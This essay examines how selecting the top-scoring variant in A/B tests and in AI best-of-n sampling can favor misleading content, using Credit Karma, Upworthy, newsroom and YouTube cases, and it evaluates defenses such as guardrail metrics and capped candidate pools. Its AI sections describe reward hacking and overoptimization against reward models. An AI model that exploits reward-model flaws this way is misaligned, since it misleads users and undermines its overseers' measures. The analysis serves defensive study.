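# Guardrail metrics and limited candidate pools as defenses against deception found by selection

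## How testing finds misleading variants, and where it can be stopped

Websites, advertisers and AI developers often choose a message by testing several versions on people, or on a model that imitates people's judgments, and keeping the one with the best score. The score is usually something quick to measure, such as clicks. A version can get more clicks by being clearer or more useful than its rivals, or by giving readers a false belief. Both raise the score, so a misleading version can win even when nobody set out to mislead. Experimenters have several defenses against this, and some remain much more effective than others as the number of versions grows.

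### The Credit Karma case

Credit Karma runs a website and an app where members can check their credit scores, and it advertises other firms' credit cards and loans to them. From at least February 2018 until April 2021, it told many members that they were "pre-approved" for a card. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive trade practices, alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), that the card companies had not approved these members. It also alleged that, for many of the offers, the companies refused almost a third of those who applied. When someone applied, the lender checked their credit report, and this "hard inquiry" often lowered the scores of people it then turned down.

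Credit Karma had run an A/B test comparing "pre-approved" with a claim that users had "excellent" odds of approval. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see one of two versions and counts what each group does. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, apart from chance differences, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version. "Pre-approved" drew more clicks, but the public copy of the complaint redacts how many more.

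The FTC alleged that Credit Karma knew the phrase gave people false certainty and used it deliberately. The company's training materials for support staff listed "I was declined for a pre-approved credit card offer" among common issues. One support employee conceded to an exasperated customer that if a good chance was all the company could offer, "then we should call it that". Some emails included a qualification below the "Apply now" button that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card, but the FTC alleged that this figure was also false.

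So Credit Karma is a poor example of deception without intent, but it does show how testing can select a misleading version. A click from a misled reader counts as much as any other, so the click counts would have been the same if the team had sincerely thought "pre-approved" was fair shorthand. The term *misleading variant* therefore covers any version that scores well by giving its audience a false belief, whatever its author intended.

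These remain allegations, which Credit Karma neither admitted nor denied. The FTC's final order, issued in January 2023, required the company to pay $3 million for consumer redress and forbids misleading claims about approval or the odds of it. It also requires the company, for five years, to make records of its A/B tests and other user research on such claims, and to keep each record for five years. The FTC (2022) put the civil penalty for each breach of such an order at up to $46,517. The *Star-Telegram* (2024) reported that Susannah Wright, Credit Karma's chief legal officer, said the company "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, no longer used the terms, and had settled to avoid disruption.

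Nobody really knows how typical the case is. The FTC treated it as an example of "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices against their own interests. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, discussed the settlement in *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns" Is an Attempt at Regulatory Overreach That Will Hurt Consumers* (2023) and found the evidence of an unchecked problem weak. By contrast, the law article *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* says that such designs are presumably spreading because firms' own A/B tests have shown that they maximize profit. The article can only presume this because firms keep those tests secret. The record-keeping duty gives the regulator access to them at only one company.

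In this case, testing only two variants was enough to find a misleading phrase. Credit Karma could have used the refusal rate as a veto, with a rule that a winning phrase does not go out if too many of the people who respond to it are refused. A measure used this way is called a *guardrail metric*. It is not the goal of the test, but it can block a winner if it gets worse.

Complaints to the regulator would have made a much poorer guardrail. The FTC received roughly thirty about these offers in the five years before it announced the case, which would hardly have stopped the campaign, and nearly 900 in the five months after. The campaign may have affected half a million people. The FTC later sent notices to 497,425 who might be eligible for a payment, and eventually sent more than $2.5 million to the 50,994 who filed valid claims.

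### The same operation in AI

A *variant*, or *candidate*, is one of the versions that compete in a test. Variants come from the *candidate pool*, which is everything the writers might have proposed, weighted by how likely they were to propose it. The *proxy* is the measured quantity that decides the winner. Credit Karma's proxy was clicks, which stood in for something like members finding a card they could actually get. A company with enough traffic can test many variants at once. It tests n of them and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

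AI developers do this as well and call it *best-of-n sampling*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a short algorithm. The algorithm draws n responses independently from the *reference model*, which is the language model before any optimization. It scores each response with a proxy, typically a *reward model*, which is a second model trained to predict what people will approve of. It then returns only the response with the highest score. This is equivalent to an A/B test with n arms, with the reference model in place of copywriters and the reward model in place of users.

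Best-of-n is crude but works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* reports that WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, a more elaborate method that adjusts the model itself toward higher reward. (Goodhart's law is the warning that a measure stops being a good one when people turn it into a target.) *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that, under minimal conditions, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for producing answers that win pairwise comparisons. The paper also finds that best-of-n is still open to *reward hacking*, in which an answer scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, and proposes a modified version that provably removes the problem in the setting it studies.

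The two procedures don't match exactly. People don't write headlines as independent draws from a fixed distribution, since the second draft usually reacts to the first. And a click rate from a few thousand users is partly luck, whereas the reward model in this algorithm gives the same response the same score every time. Testers can reduce the effect of luck by showing each variant to more people, but this doesn't help with a false belief, because new readers will pick it up at the same rate as the earlier ones.

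A score can be treated as the sum of real merit and error, where error is whatever raises the score without serving the reader. A high score can come from either part, and the highest of many scores will tend to have a good deal of both, so picking the top scorer favors misleading variants. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is usually someone who overestimated the item, which economists call the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues apply this idea to best-of-n, where having more candidates raises the chance that the winner's score far overstates its quality.

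More selection does not always make the result worse. Khalaf and colleagues prove, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, that as selection gets stronger, the average true quality of the winner either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. In the last pattern, AI researchers call the falling stretch *overoptimization*, because the proxy score keeps rising while true quality gets worse. The paper's abstract describes this pattern as inevitable, but the theorem allows all four. An experimenter who looks only at proxy scores cannot tell the four apart, because the proxy rises in every one.

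### How hard a test selects

The number of variants is one measure of *selection strength*. AI researchers often use another, *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), because it also covers training methods in which there is no n to count. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Call the pool's distribution p and the distribution of winners q. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard definition:

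KL(q‖p) = the average, over candidates y drawn from q, of ln( q(y) / p(y) )

To calculate the divergence, we work out how many times more likely a winner is to come out of the selection than straight out of the pool, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over all the winners the process might produce. If selection changes nothing, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. If the pool yields a certain headline one time in ten and the selection always ends with that headline, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 *nats*, a unit named after the natural logarithm. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* also describes the divergence as the average extra surprise of an observer who expects draws from p when they really come from q.

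For best-of-n the answer is a simple formula. OpenAI suggests a first guess of ln n, since keeping the best of n is roughly like drawing only from the top 1/n of the pool. The exact figure is slightly lower:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, we first replace each candidate's score with its rank in the pool, expressed as a number u between 0 and 1, so that a single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. All n draws fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

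The last column of the table gives the chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw from the pool, which is n/(n + 1) when there are no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that the chance is never higher.

| Variants compared (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 75% |
| 25 | 2.26 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

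Divergence grows slowly, since each doubling of n adds less than 0.7 nats. With 25 variants, the winner already beats nearly everything else in the pool. Increasing the number to 1,000 mostly shifts the winner to the extreme top of the proxy scores, which a variant can reach through unusual merit or an unusually effective falsehood. The last row is included because OpenAI typically reached around 10 nats with reinforcement learning, in settings such as text summarization, before true quality began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 candidates per answer, though OpenAI notes that nats from different methods are not fully comparable.

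The formula is exact only when draws never tie. Researchers had long used it as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues showed that in general it is an upper bound. Ties can occur even if every possible output has its own score, because the same output can be drawn twice. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, but the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because the most selection can do is choose the better output every time. A small pool therefore limits the effect of selection, however much testing is done.

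The gap is negligible for long and varied answers. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, or 0.0012 nats when n = 25 and δ is one in a million. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models, including ones with continuous outputs.

Nats measure how strongly a process selects from its pool of candidates, but the harm depends on what the pool contains. If the two Credit Karma phrases count as two draws from what a marketing department might write, the test applied at most 0.19 nats of selection, which is about as weak as selection gets. That was enough for the allegedly false phrase to win because it was already one of the two candidates. A later worked example calculates how often a misleading variant wins, which also depends on how much the falsehood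 adds to its score.

### Three points at which a defense can act

A test ranks a pool of variants by some measure and picks a winner, and an experimenter can intervene at any of these points. Editors can read the pool of drafts and remove the misleading ones before any user sees them. For an AI system, a restricted candidate distribution limits the pool to outputs that a trusted source would plausibly have produced. The experimenter can also change the measure, ranking variants by something longer-term than clicks, such as watch time or return visits. The *KL penalty* changes the measure too, by subtracting a penalty from the proxy score when the model moves away from the reference model. With a guardrail metric, the experimenter rejects the winner if the metric has worsened by more than an agreed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*.

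In an invented example using Credit Karma's two phrases, 30 of every 1,000 people apply after reading "excellent odds" and 36 after reading "pre-approved", and lenders refuse a third of the applicants in both groups. (The complaint gives no refusal rate for the "excellent" wording.) If the test counts cards issued instead of clicks, which is slower but much closer to what members want, "pre-approved" still wins, by 24 cards to 20. The better measure still favors the false claim because the claim also brings in more people who qualify.

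Whether a guardrail catches the winner depends on the metric. If the metric is the share of applicants refused, the winner passes, because the share is one third in both groups. If it is the number of people refused, the winner does worse, with 12 per 1,000 against 10. But the guardrail's margin has to be tighter than two people per thousand, and by the usual statistical standards a test needs about 43,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small. A simpler guardrail would be a fixed ceiling that blocks any phrase promising approval if lenders refuse more than, say, one applicant in twenty. That rule needs no comparison between the groups, but someone has to have thought about what the phrase promises.

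A reviewer reading the two phrases before the test could have spotted the misleading one without these figures, just by knowing that no card company had approved anyone yet. Checking two phrases this way takes a minute, but checking a thousand requires someone to read them all.

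## Upworthy, 2013–2015: editors decide what is tested and what is published

Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley started Upworthy, a US website, in 2012 to draw large audiences to "stuff that matters". Its staff took material they admired from around the web, wrote new headlines for it, and tested the headlines on readers before choosing one. By the end of 2013, press reports were calling Upworthy the fastest-growing media company in the world. The company later gave its test records to researchers. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 150,817 variants (about five a test) shown 538 million times in total. Editors decided which variants to test and which to publish, so the archive gives some idea of how much protection such review offers against deception.

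### From 25 drafts to one headline

Upworthy told its staff to write 25 headlines for every story. Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) quotes the company's 2012 slide deck: number 24 "will suck", and then number 25 "will be a gift from the headline gods". Upworthy expected writers who had used up the obvious headlines to get desperate and try something unusual.

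Editors picked the most promising drafts and combined them with images into "packages", the variants in each test. The website chose a package at random for each browser session and showed it as a link on Upworthy's other pages, sometimes so far down that many visitors never saw it. Only one test ran at a time.

Editors followed the test on a dashboard that showed each package's viewers, clicks and "significance". This last figure compared the package's click rate with those of earlier packages on the same pages. It was not statistical significance, and the engineers kept changing its formula. Editors stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then either wrote new packages for another test or chose one to publish, sometimes one other than the top scorer.

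Editors could therefore block a misleading headline before or after the test, but it is hard to know how often they did. About a third of the packages in Upworthy's system, 78,232, never competed in a test. Editors rejected at most that many, because the count includes drafts that writers never submitted and packages that ran alone in a test. The archive also does not record why editors dropped a headline, so researchers cannot tell whether they considered it dull or false. Most of the 25 drafts probably never entered the system, since it holds only about seven packages per test. The archive does mark the package that editors published after a test, so a researcher could count how often they passed over the leading one, but Matias and colleagues say only that this happened "sometimes".

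The strength of the selection depends on how well editors could predict clicks. A typical test had four packages, and keeping the best of four is 0.64 nats of selection by the formula given earlier. The total for the whole process would be the same 0.64 nats if editors were guessing when they chose which of the 25 drafts to test, and would rise to 2.26 nats, equivalent to best-of-25, if they could rank all the drafts perfectly by future clicks.

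Some evidence suggests that the editors were closer to guessing which headlines would get more clicks. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on testing content with the help of language models, reports a survey in which people tried to pick the catchier headline from pairs of Upworthy headlines. They did no better than chance, even though the headlines in each pair had clearly different click rates. Upworthy's editors saw test results every day and may have been better at picking. They could also rework a disappointing set of packages and test again, so some stories went through more selection than a single test of four.

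### How much of a win was luck

Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues (2024), in *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*, report that the median Upworthy test had 14,342 showings and 201 clicks, or about 50 clicks per package when split among four. A count of 50 typically varies by about 7, or 14%, in either direction by chance. If four equally good packages compete, the winner's measured click rate will on average be about 15% above their true rate by luck alone. Upworthy never calculated in advance how much traffic a test needed. Editors judged by eye when to stop, which probably inflated the winner's rate further, because an editor is more likely to stop a test when one package seems well ahead.

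This noise weakens selection, because a false headline that attracts more clicks on average will often lose to an honest one that got lucky. But it gives little protection over thousands of stories, because the luck averages out and the false headlines' advantage remains.

In a 2024 correction, Matias reported that 22% of the tests, all from between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014, may not have been properly randomized. A reader of the archive had noticed that packages in the same test had suspiciously unequal numbers of viewers. The researchers' best guess is that the fault lay in a cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle bursts of traffic. The cache seems to have served everyone a copy of the page with one package until that copy expired, then done the same with the next package. Each package would then have reached different people at different hours, and one could have won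 because it was shown at a better time.

Matias advises against using these tests to study cause and effect. The teams that had already published such studies repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Upworthy's editors had already picked and published winners from those tests.

### What won

Effects of wording that are too small to detect in one test can show up across thousands. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and had them reviewed before they received the main data. They kept the 12,448 tests that compared different headlines for the same story, which contained 53,699 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline, then estimated how these words affected clicks.

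In a headline of average length (15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a low click rate. Nieman Lab points out that a 2% increase turns a click rate of 1% into 1.02%. Sad words increased clicks, joyful and fearful words reduced them, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers had expected both fearful and angry words to increase clicks.

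Other studies of the archive looked at other features. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines. According to Matias's summary, "I", "she" and "they" raised clicks while "we" lowered them. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of negative wording and mentions of group identity add together. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) tested many cues recommended by earlier research and by industry. The cues affected clicks, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the advice, so an editor who followed it could have chosen packages that drew fewer clicks.

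None of this is evidence of deception. Robertson and colleagues reproduce a test of headlines for a story about a little girl choosing between cartoons of children. The winner, with a click rate of 1.10%, was "I Knew Which One She's [sic] Pick, But It Still Crushed Me". In the last-place headline, at 0.66%, the girl's words revealed something troubling about the world. The winning headline reveals almost nothing about the story, which is why people click, but it contains nothing false. Upworthy called this a "curiosity gap", according to Nieman Lab. Ottaviani and colleagues similarly distinguish clickbait as a style from clickbait as any text optimized for clicks.

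Upworthy replied to the negativity study. It defined clickbait as a headline that promises something the story doesn't deliver, and said it had never done that. It also objected that a headline such as "5 times Jimmy Carter proved the haters wrong" contains two negative words but isn't negative. That objection is fair. The denial of clickbait is the company's own account of its past, and the archive can't confirm or refute it, because it records the number of clicks on each package but not whether the headline was accurate or how readers felt after seeing the story.

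A study by the Engaging News Project, which did not use Upworthy's data, comes closer to measuring disappointment. It found that headlines phrased as questions gave people lower expectations of the story than traditional headlines did. Headlines in Upworthy's style, which refer to something in the story without naming it, got much the same reactions as traditional ones. But the study measured expectations before reading, and a misleading headline does harm by creating expectations that the story fails to meet. Measuring that would require comparing a large sample of winning and losing headlines with their stories. The archive includes each story's opening sentence or paragraph, which would be a start.

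### Reviewers who wanted the same thing as the test

Editors can catch misleading variants only if they look for them. Upworthy's staff described their work to Matias and colleagues as imagining and comparing the most influential packages possible. The editors were therefore selecting for something very close to what the click test measured, and a false headline that seemed irresistible would have had a good chance of passing both.

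In an invented example, five of a writer's 25 drafts are misleading and the editor picks four to test. If the editor's choice is unrelated to accuracy, the four will include at least one misleading draft 62% of the time. If the editor first removes misleading drafts, catching each with a probability of 80%, the figure falls to 17%. If the editor instead picks the drafts that look most clickable, and misleading drafts tend to look more clickable, the figure rises above 62%, which is worse than choosing at random.

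There are reasons to think Upworthy's review was better than this. Its staff chose stories they considered "awesome, meaningful, and visual", so they cared about more than traffic, at least when choosing what to cover. They also sometimes overruled the click counts, though possibly for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as disliking the winner's tone or distrusting a narrow lead. And if editors were as bad at predicting clicks as the people in the *LOLA* survey, their search for influential packages would have done little harm or good, since they couldn't tell which ones those were. I put more weight on the stated aim than on these exceptions, because the published account of the workflow describes no step at which someone had to check a headline against its story.

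The documented restraint came later, and partly from outside Upworthy. In March 2015, Koechley apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and promised to change. In 2016, Facebook announced that it had adjusted its News Feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees, to make headlines in the style associated with Upworthy less visible. This was a veto by a company that did not share Upworthy's proxy. Upworthy could not overrule it by pointing to a winning test, and had good reason to care because much of its audience had come from Facebook.

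However, Facebook's veto applied to a style, so it would have demoted an honest headline with a curiosity gap and passed a false one in plain prose. It came more than a year after the archive ends, when the style was already fading. Upworthy dates the style's decline to around 2014, when too many other sites had copied it. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell over the archive's period and suggested that readers had grown used to the headlines. Upworthy says it no longer tests multiple headlines to see which gets the most clicks.

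### Newsrooms where editors can veto for accuracy

Other newsrooms have separated the editors' job more clearly from the test. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019) interviewed ten people in 2018, most of whom ran or promoted headline testing at news organizations. The interviewees consistently said that only editors judged accuracy. An editor could refuse any headline that seemed factually wrong or missed the point of the story, however many clicks it might get. Upworthy's published workflow does not include this kind of review, which a headline can fail even when it is a certain winner in the test.

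But testing also puts pressure on the editors. One interviewee said some reporters wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win. Another thought editors had historically confused being ethical with being dull. A third valued test data as an "objective third party" in disagreements with writers and editors. In two of the newsrooms, the system published the winner automatically, with no review after the test.

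Several newsrooms also used test results to teach people how to write headlines. One interviewee said that sharing what succeeds and fails "helps train a whole newsroom over time to get better". This may well improve headlines, but it also gradually teaches the people who write the variants, and perhaps those who review them, to judge headlines by the proxy, clicks. Eight of the ten interviewees said they disliked clickbait, but hardly any saw an ethical problem with choosing headlines by clicks, because they trusted editorial judgment to keep the practice within acceptable limits. Most of the interviewees ran the tests themselves, so we don't know whether reporters and editors would have been as unconcerned.

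An accuracy veto also doesn't control what a headline emphasizes. The *New York Times* has said that it shows half its homepage readers one headline and the other half another for about half an hour, then keeps the one that attracted more readers. *How the New York Times A/B tests their headlines* (2021), a post by a blogger with no connection to the paper, tracked the homepage every five minutes for three weeks. About 29% of articles appeared under more than one headline, and none had more than eight. The share of articles tested must be lower, because the 29% includes articles whose headlines changed only to correct a typo or update a developing story.

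The blogger found this restrained, and suggested that a paper that depends mainly on subscriptions can't risk annoying its readers. Even so, headlines tended to become more dramatic as they changed. The final headline on a report about Oprah Winfrey's two-hour interview with Meghan Markle was about Markle's thoughts of suicide, a subject that took up about five minutes of the interview, according to the blogger. An editor checking for accuracy would have had no reason to object, but a reader could easily get the wrong idea of the interview.

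Most newsrooms test few headlines at a time, which puts little strain on their editors. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) analyzed 140,918 tests that publishers ran with software from Chartbeat, an analytics company. Almost three quarters compared only two headlines, and 0.6% compared six or more. The median winner got a click rate 23% above the average for its test. When publishers repeated a test with identical headlines, the winner changed in 26% of tests with two headlines and almost 44% of those with four, so some of the winners' advantage was due to luck or circumstance.

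An editor's veto has therefore been tried mainly against weak and noisy selection. Under the invented rates used above, one draft in five misleads and the editor catches four out of five of those, so a two-headline test contains a misleading headline about 8% of the time. A test of a thousand headlines would contain about 40, even if the editor read the last as carefully as the first. Those 40 would have already fooled a professional who was looking for them, so they would probably fool readers too.

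## YouTube's thumbnail tests: three variants, judged by watch time

A newsroom editor can read every headline before a test, but YouTube has far too many videos to check every thumbnail, the still image that advertises a video. *Separating Clicks from Baits* (Naveed, Pervez and colleagues, 2026) puts uploads at more than 20 million a day. YouTube's tool for testing thumbnails relies on two other defenses. Creators can compare at most three variants at a time, and the tool picks the one that produces the most watch time, even if another gets more clicks.

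### How the tool picks a winner

YouTube announced the tool in 2023 and began its general release in June 2024. At first it tested only thumbnails. PPC Land's *YouTube expands A/B testing to include titles alongside thumbnails* (2025) reports that YouTube added titles on December 9, 2025. According to YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails*, a creator can now enter up to three titles, thumbnails or combinations of the two. YouTube shows them at the same time to roughly equal groups of viewers for up to two weeks.

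When the test ends, YouTube shows everyone the variant with the largest share of watch time if its lead is statistically significant. Otherwise, it shows the variant the creator uploaded first. The creator can override either choice.

YouTube says it doesn't use click-through rate because a good thumbnail also helps viewers understand what a video is about, so that they don't waste time on the wrong one. When the tool came out, YouTube (2024) added that watch time already includes clicks, since people have to click before they can watch. A creator who pursued clicks alone could end up making clickbait that viewers soon abandon. Many competing tools judge by clicks alone. They also show the variants one after another, which can distort the comparison much as the suspected cache fault did at Upworthy.

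### A misleading thumbnail that loses, then wins

In an invented example, a creator tests two thumbnails for a 20-minute video about repairing an old car, and 10,000 people see each. The honest one shows the car and attracts 500 car enthusiasts, who watch for six minutes on average.

The misleading thumbnail shows a film star beside the car, though the star never appears in the video. It attracts 500 of the star's fans, but 200 of the car enthusiasts now scroll past because they take it for celebrity gossip. The other 300 click and watch for six minutes, while the fans stop watching after an average of 1.2 minutes. The misleading thumbnail gets 60% more clicks but 20% less watch time, so it loses YouTube's test.

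Now suppose the fans stay for three minutes because the narrator keeps hinting that a special guest is coming. If nothing else changes, the misleading thumbnail wins on both measures.

| Thumbnail | Clicks | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 500 | 3,000 |
| Misleading, fans stay 1.2 minutes | 800 | 2,400 |
| Misleading, fans stay 3 minutes | 800 | 3,300 |

The result flips when the fans stay longer than 2.4 minutes, even if they don't enjoy the video or find what they came for. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, heard from YouTube users who had been drawn into clickbait videos they didn't want the site to recommend again.

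An extra click can never reduce total watch time, because even a fan who leaves in disgust after ten seconds adds ten seconds. The misleading thumbnail lost the first version of the test only because it put off 200 people who would have liked the video. If they had clicked anyway, it would have won no matter how quickly the fans left. Judging by watch time therefore protects against a thumbnail that puts off the video's natural audience, but much less against one that attracts extra viewers by misleading them. YouTube warns that poor retention can hurt a video's performance later, but that happens after the test has picked its winner.

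Watch time also varies more from person to person than clicks do. With ordinary variation, the 300-minute lead in the last row would usually not be statistically significant with 10,000 viewers per thumbnail. YouTube would then keep whichever thumbnail was uploaded first.

### Chartbeat's fifteen seconds

Chartbeat's headline tests also count engagement after the click. The company defines a "quality click" as one followed by at least 15 seconds of engaged time on the article. Its *Thompson Sampling Methodology* explains that Chartbeat combines click rates with engagement to discourage clickbait, but gives no formula. The software shows each headline in proportion to its current probability of being the best, so readers quickly stop seeing weak headlines. A headline normally wins once that probability reaches 95%.

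Fifteen seconds is enough to read about 60 words, which is often too few to discover that a headline was false. If Chartbeat's threshold applied to the car video and every fan stayed at least 15 seconds, the misleading thumbnail would win with 800 quality clicks to the honest one's 500, even in the version where watch time rejected it. But the threshold gives no extra credit for keeping someone waiting for ten minutes, so a writer has less reason to drag out the suspense.

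In Chartbeat's *Webinar Recap*, Travis Hunter, who managed the front page of the sports site Bleacher Report, called the engaged-time figures "clickbait insurance". He also said that testing had freed his team to take more risks with headlines. If a headline does badly, few people see it. Taking more risks may produce livelier headlines, but it also adds riskier candidates to the pool that engaged time is used to screen.

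Chartbeat sets no limit on the number of headlines in a test. Its *Headline Testing 101* recommends at least four or five, and the company has seen a publisher test 17. In Chartbeat's analysis of almost 10,000 tests, the winner's click rate was typically 23% above the average headline's with two variants and over 50% above with five. A newsroom that wants traffic has good reason to keep adding headlines, even though each one slows the test.

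### What a limit of three leaves out

Choosing the best of three variants applies 0.43 nats of selection by the best-of-n formula. If one thumbnail in five is misleading, a random set of three will include at least one misleading thumbnail 49% of the time, and a random set of 25 will over 99% of the time. The three-variant limit helps most when misleading thumbnails are rare, and it does nothing if the creator picks three misleading ones.

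The limit also applies only to a single test. YouTube tells creators to test as soon as a video goes up, again after 72 hours, and then whenever they like, even years later. Each new test can keep the last winner and add two challengers, so twelve tests could compare 25 thumbnails within 24 weeks. Upworthy's writers drafted the same number of headlines for each story. If the best thumbnail won every test, this selection would amount to 2.26 nats. Creators can also make dozens of thumbnails and choose three by eye to test, or use another company's tool.

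Across the site, creators had used thumbnail testing more than 15 million times by September 2025, according to YouTube (2025). The winning thumbnails are public, so other creators can copy them without running any tests. YouTube assumes such copying when it advises creators that orange thumbnails may stand out until everyone uses orange, and then purple might. Creators could copy a misleading format in the same way. More of the candidates in later tests would then be misleading from the start, and a cap on the number of variants in each test would not prevent this.

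*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models how a site's measure influences what creators make for it. It assumes that creators can raise engagement, including watch time, either by improving their work or by using tricks that take less effort but that users dislike. Users refuse anything that would leave them worse off, so creators who use more tricks also have to offer more quality. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume, because creators then need less quality to compensate. Users can also end up worse off than if the site recommended acceptable content at random.

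I would not apply these results directly to misleading thumbnails. In the model, users know how good an item is, tricks included, before they choose it, so nobody is fooled. The idea that creators adapt to the measure still applies, and YouTube saw that happen soon after it adopted watch time.

### From clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube's suggestions favored videos that attracted clicks. YouTube gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of why it changed them. It began to favor videos that kept people watching, first in suggestions and later in search. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later history of its recommendations, but total viewing time rose. Some creators soon made longer videos to collect more minutes, and others made shorter ones so that viewers would finish a larger share. YouTube told both groups that changing the length wouldn't necessarily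 help.

Watch time also had problems, because people sometimes regret what they have watched. In January 2017, YouTube started using satisfaction surveys in its recommendations. Arab News reported that the surveys were reaching nearly 10% of users. YouTube later described a version in which viewers rate a video from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime", and a model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer.

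A survey of this kind could catch the film star thumbnail, since fans know by the end that they never saw the star, but it can't catch a falsehood that viewers still believe. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, said he would love satisfaction scores to push down videos claiming that the moon landing never happened, but "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things". If a thumbnail promises proof of a hoax and the video offers what looks like proof, believers have no reason to leave early or give the video one star.

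To address that problem, YouTube has human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate or deceptive. A model extends their judgments to the rest of the site, and the recommendation system demotes videos the model classes as "borderline", even if they do well on clicks, watch time and surveys.

In answer to a user's question, Goodrow said that satisfaction was the most important thing for recommendations after responsibility (Tubefilter, 2021). The thumbnail tool still picks its winner by watch time. A creator's test therefore uses a cruder measure than the system that later recommends the video.

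### The clickbait that remained

On December 18, 2024, twelve years after the change to watch time, YouTube (2024) announced stronger enforcement against "egregious clickbait", in which a title or thumbnail promises something the video doesn't deliver. One example was a title announcing a president's resignation on a video that never mentions it. Enforcement would begin in India and focus on new uploads. YouTube would remove the videos, at first without issuing a "strike", its formal penalty against a channel.

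This is good evidence that watch time was not enough. If it had reliably made such videos fail, YouTube would have had little need to look for them. Watch time may still have reduced the problem, but the announcement includes no figures that would show whether it did. YouTube gave particular attention to breaking news, where I suspect watch time works poorly, because someone eager to know what happened may watch for several minutes without learning anything.

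Outside researchers have found plenty of clickbait on the site since 2012. *Clickbait in YouTube Prevention, Detection and Analysis of the Bait* (2021) describes earlier work that used data up to January 2017 and concluded that clicking on one clickbait video was likely to bring recommendations for more. More recently, Naveed and colleagues collected 1,359 videos with misleading thumbnails from eight countries. The videos had over 7.6 billion views in total and had been online for an average of 442 days. Only 65 videos disappeared from the collection over seven weeks. India was not among the eight countries, so the study provides little evidence about the new enforcement there.

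Neither project measured how common misleading thumbnails are. Naveed and colleagues deliberately looked for them, partly by following YouTube's recommendations from one to the next. In *YTClickbait21K*, Islam, Jubaer and colleagues (2026) labeled 45% of 21,238 videos as clickbait, but the videos came from 40 channels they chose partly for their variety of clickbait strategies. Their definition of clickbait also included exaggeration and emotional manipulation.

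Naveed and colleagues propose checking thumbnails automatically before upload, which would restore something like an editor's check on the candidate pool. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, classified up to 93.8% of videos correctly. These were fairly clear cases, because the researchers had dropped any video on which their two human annotators disagreed. The model also wrongly flagged about 7% of the honest thumbnails. With 20 million uploads a day, a similar error rate would flag more than a million honest videos daily. All the models struggled with thumbnails that promised a full movie but led to a slideshow or an unrelated voiceover. Viewers might well wait a while for the movie to start, so a test based on watch time could fail to catch these too.

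No independent study seems to have tested whether choosing by watch time or engaged reading reduces misleading packaging. Some research could not test this because it uses reading time to decide what counts as misleading. *Learning to Determine the Quality of News Headlines* (2019), for instance, calls a headline misleading when many people open the article but spend little time on it. That definition misses false headlines on absorbing articles. It could also count an honest headline as misleading if readers finish the article quickly. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) found that some interested readers of a news app preferred short visits.

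A fair study would ask people to rate how accurately each thumbnail represents its video, without knowing how the thumbnail had scored. The researchers could then see whether the variants that won on watch time were more accurate than those that would have won on clicks. YouTube has records of millions of thumbnail tests, but it does not appear to have published that comparison.

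## Long-running experiments at Google, Bing and Facebook

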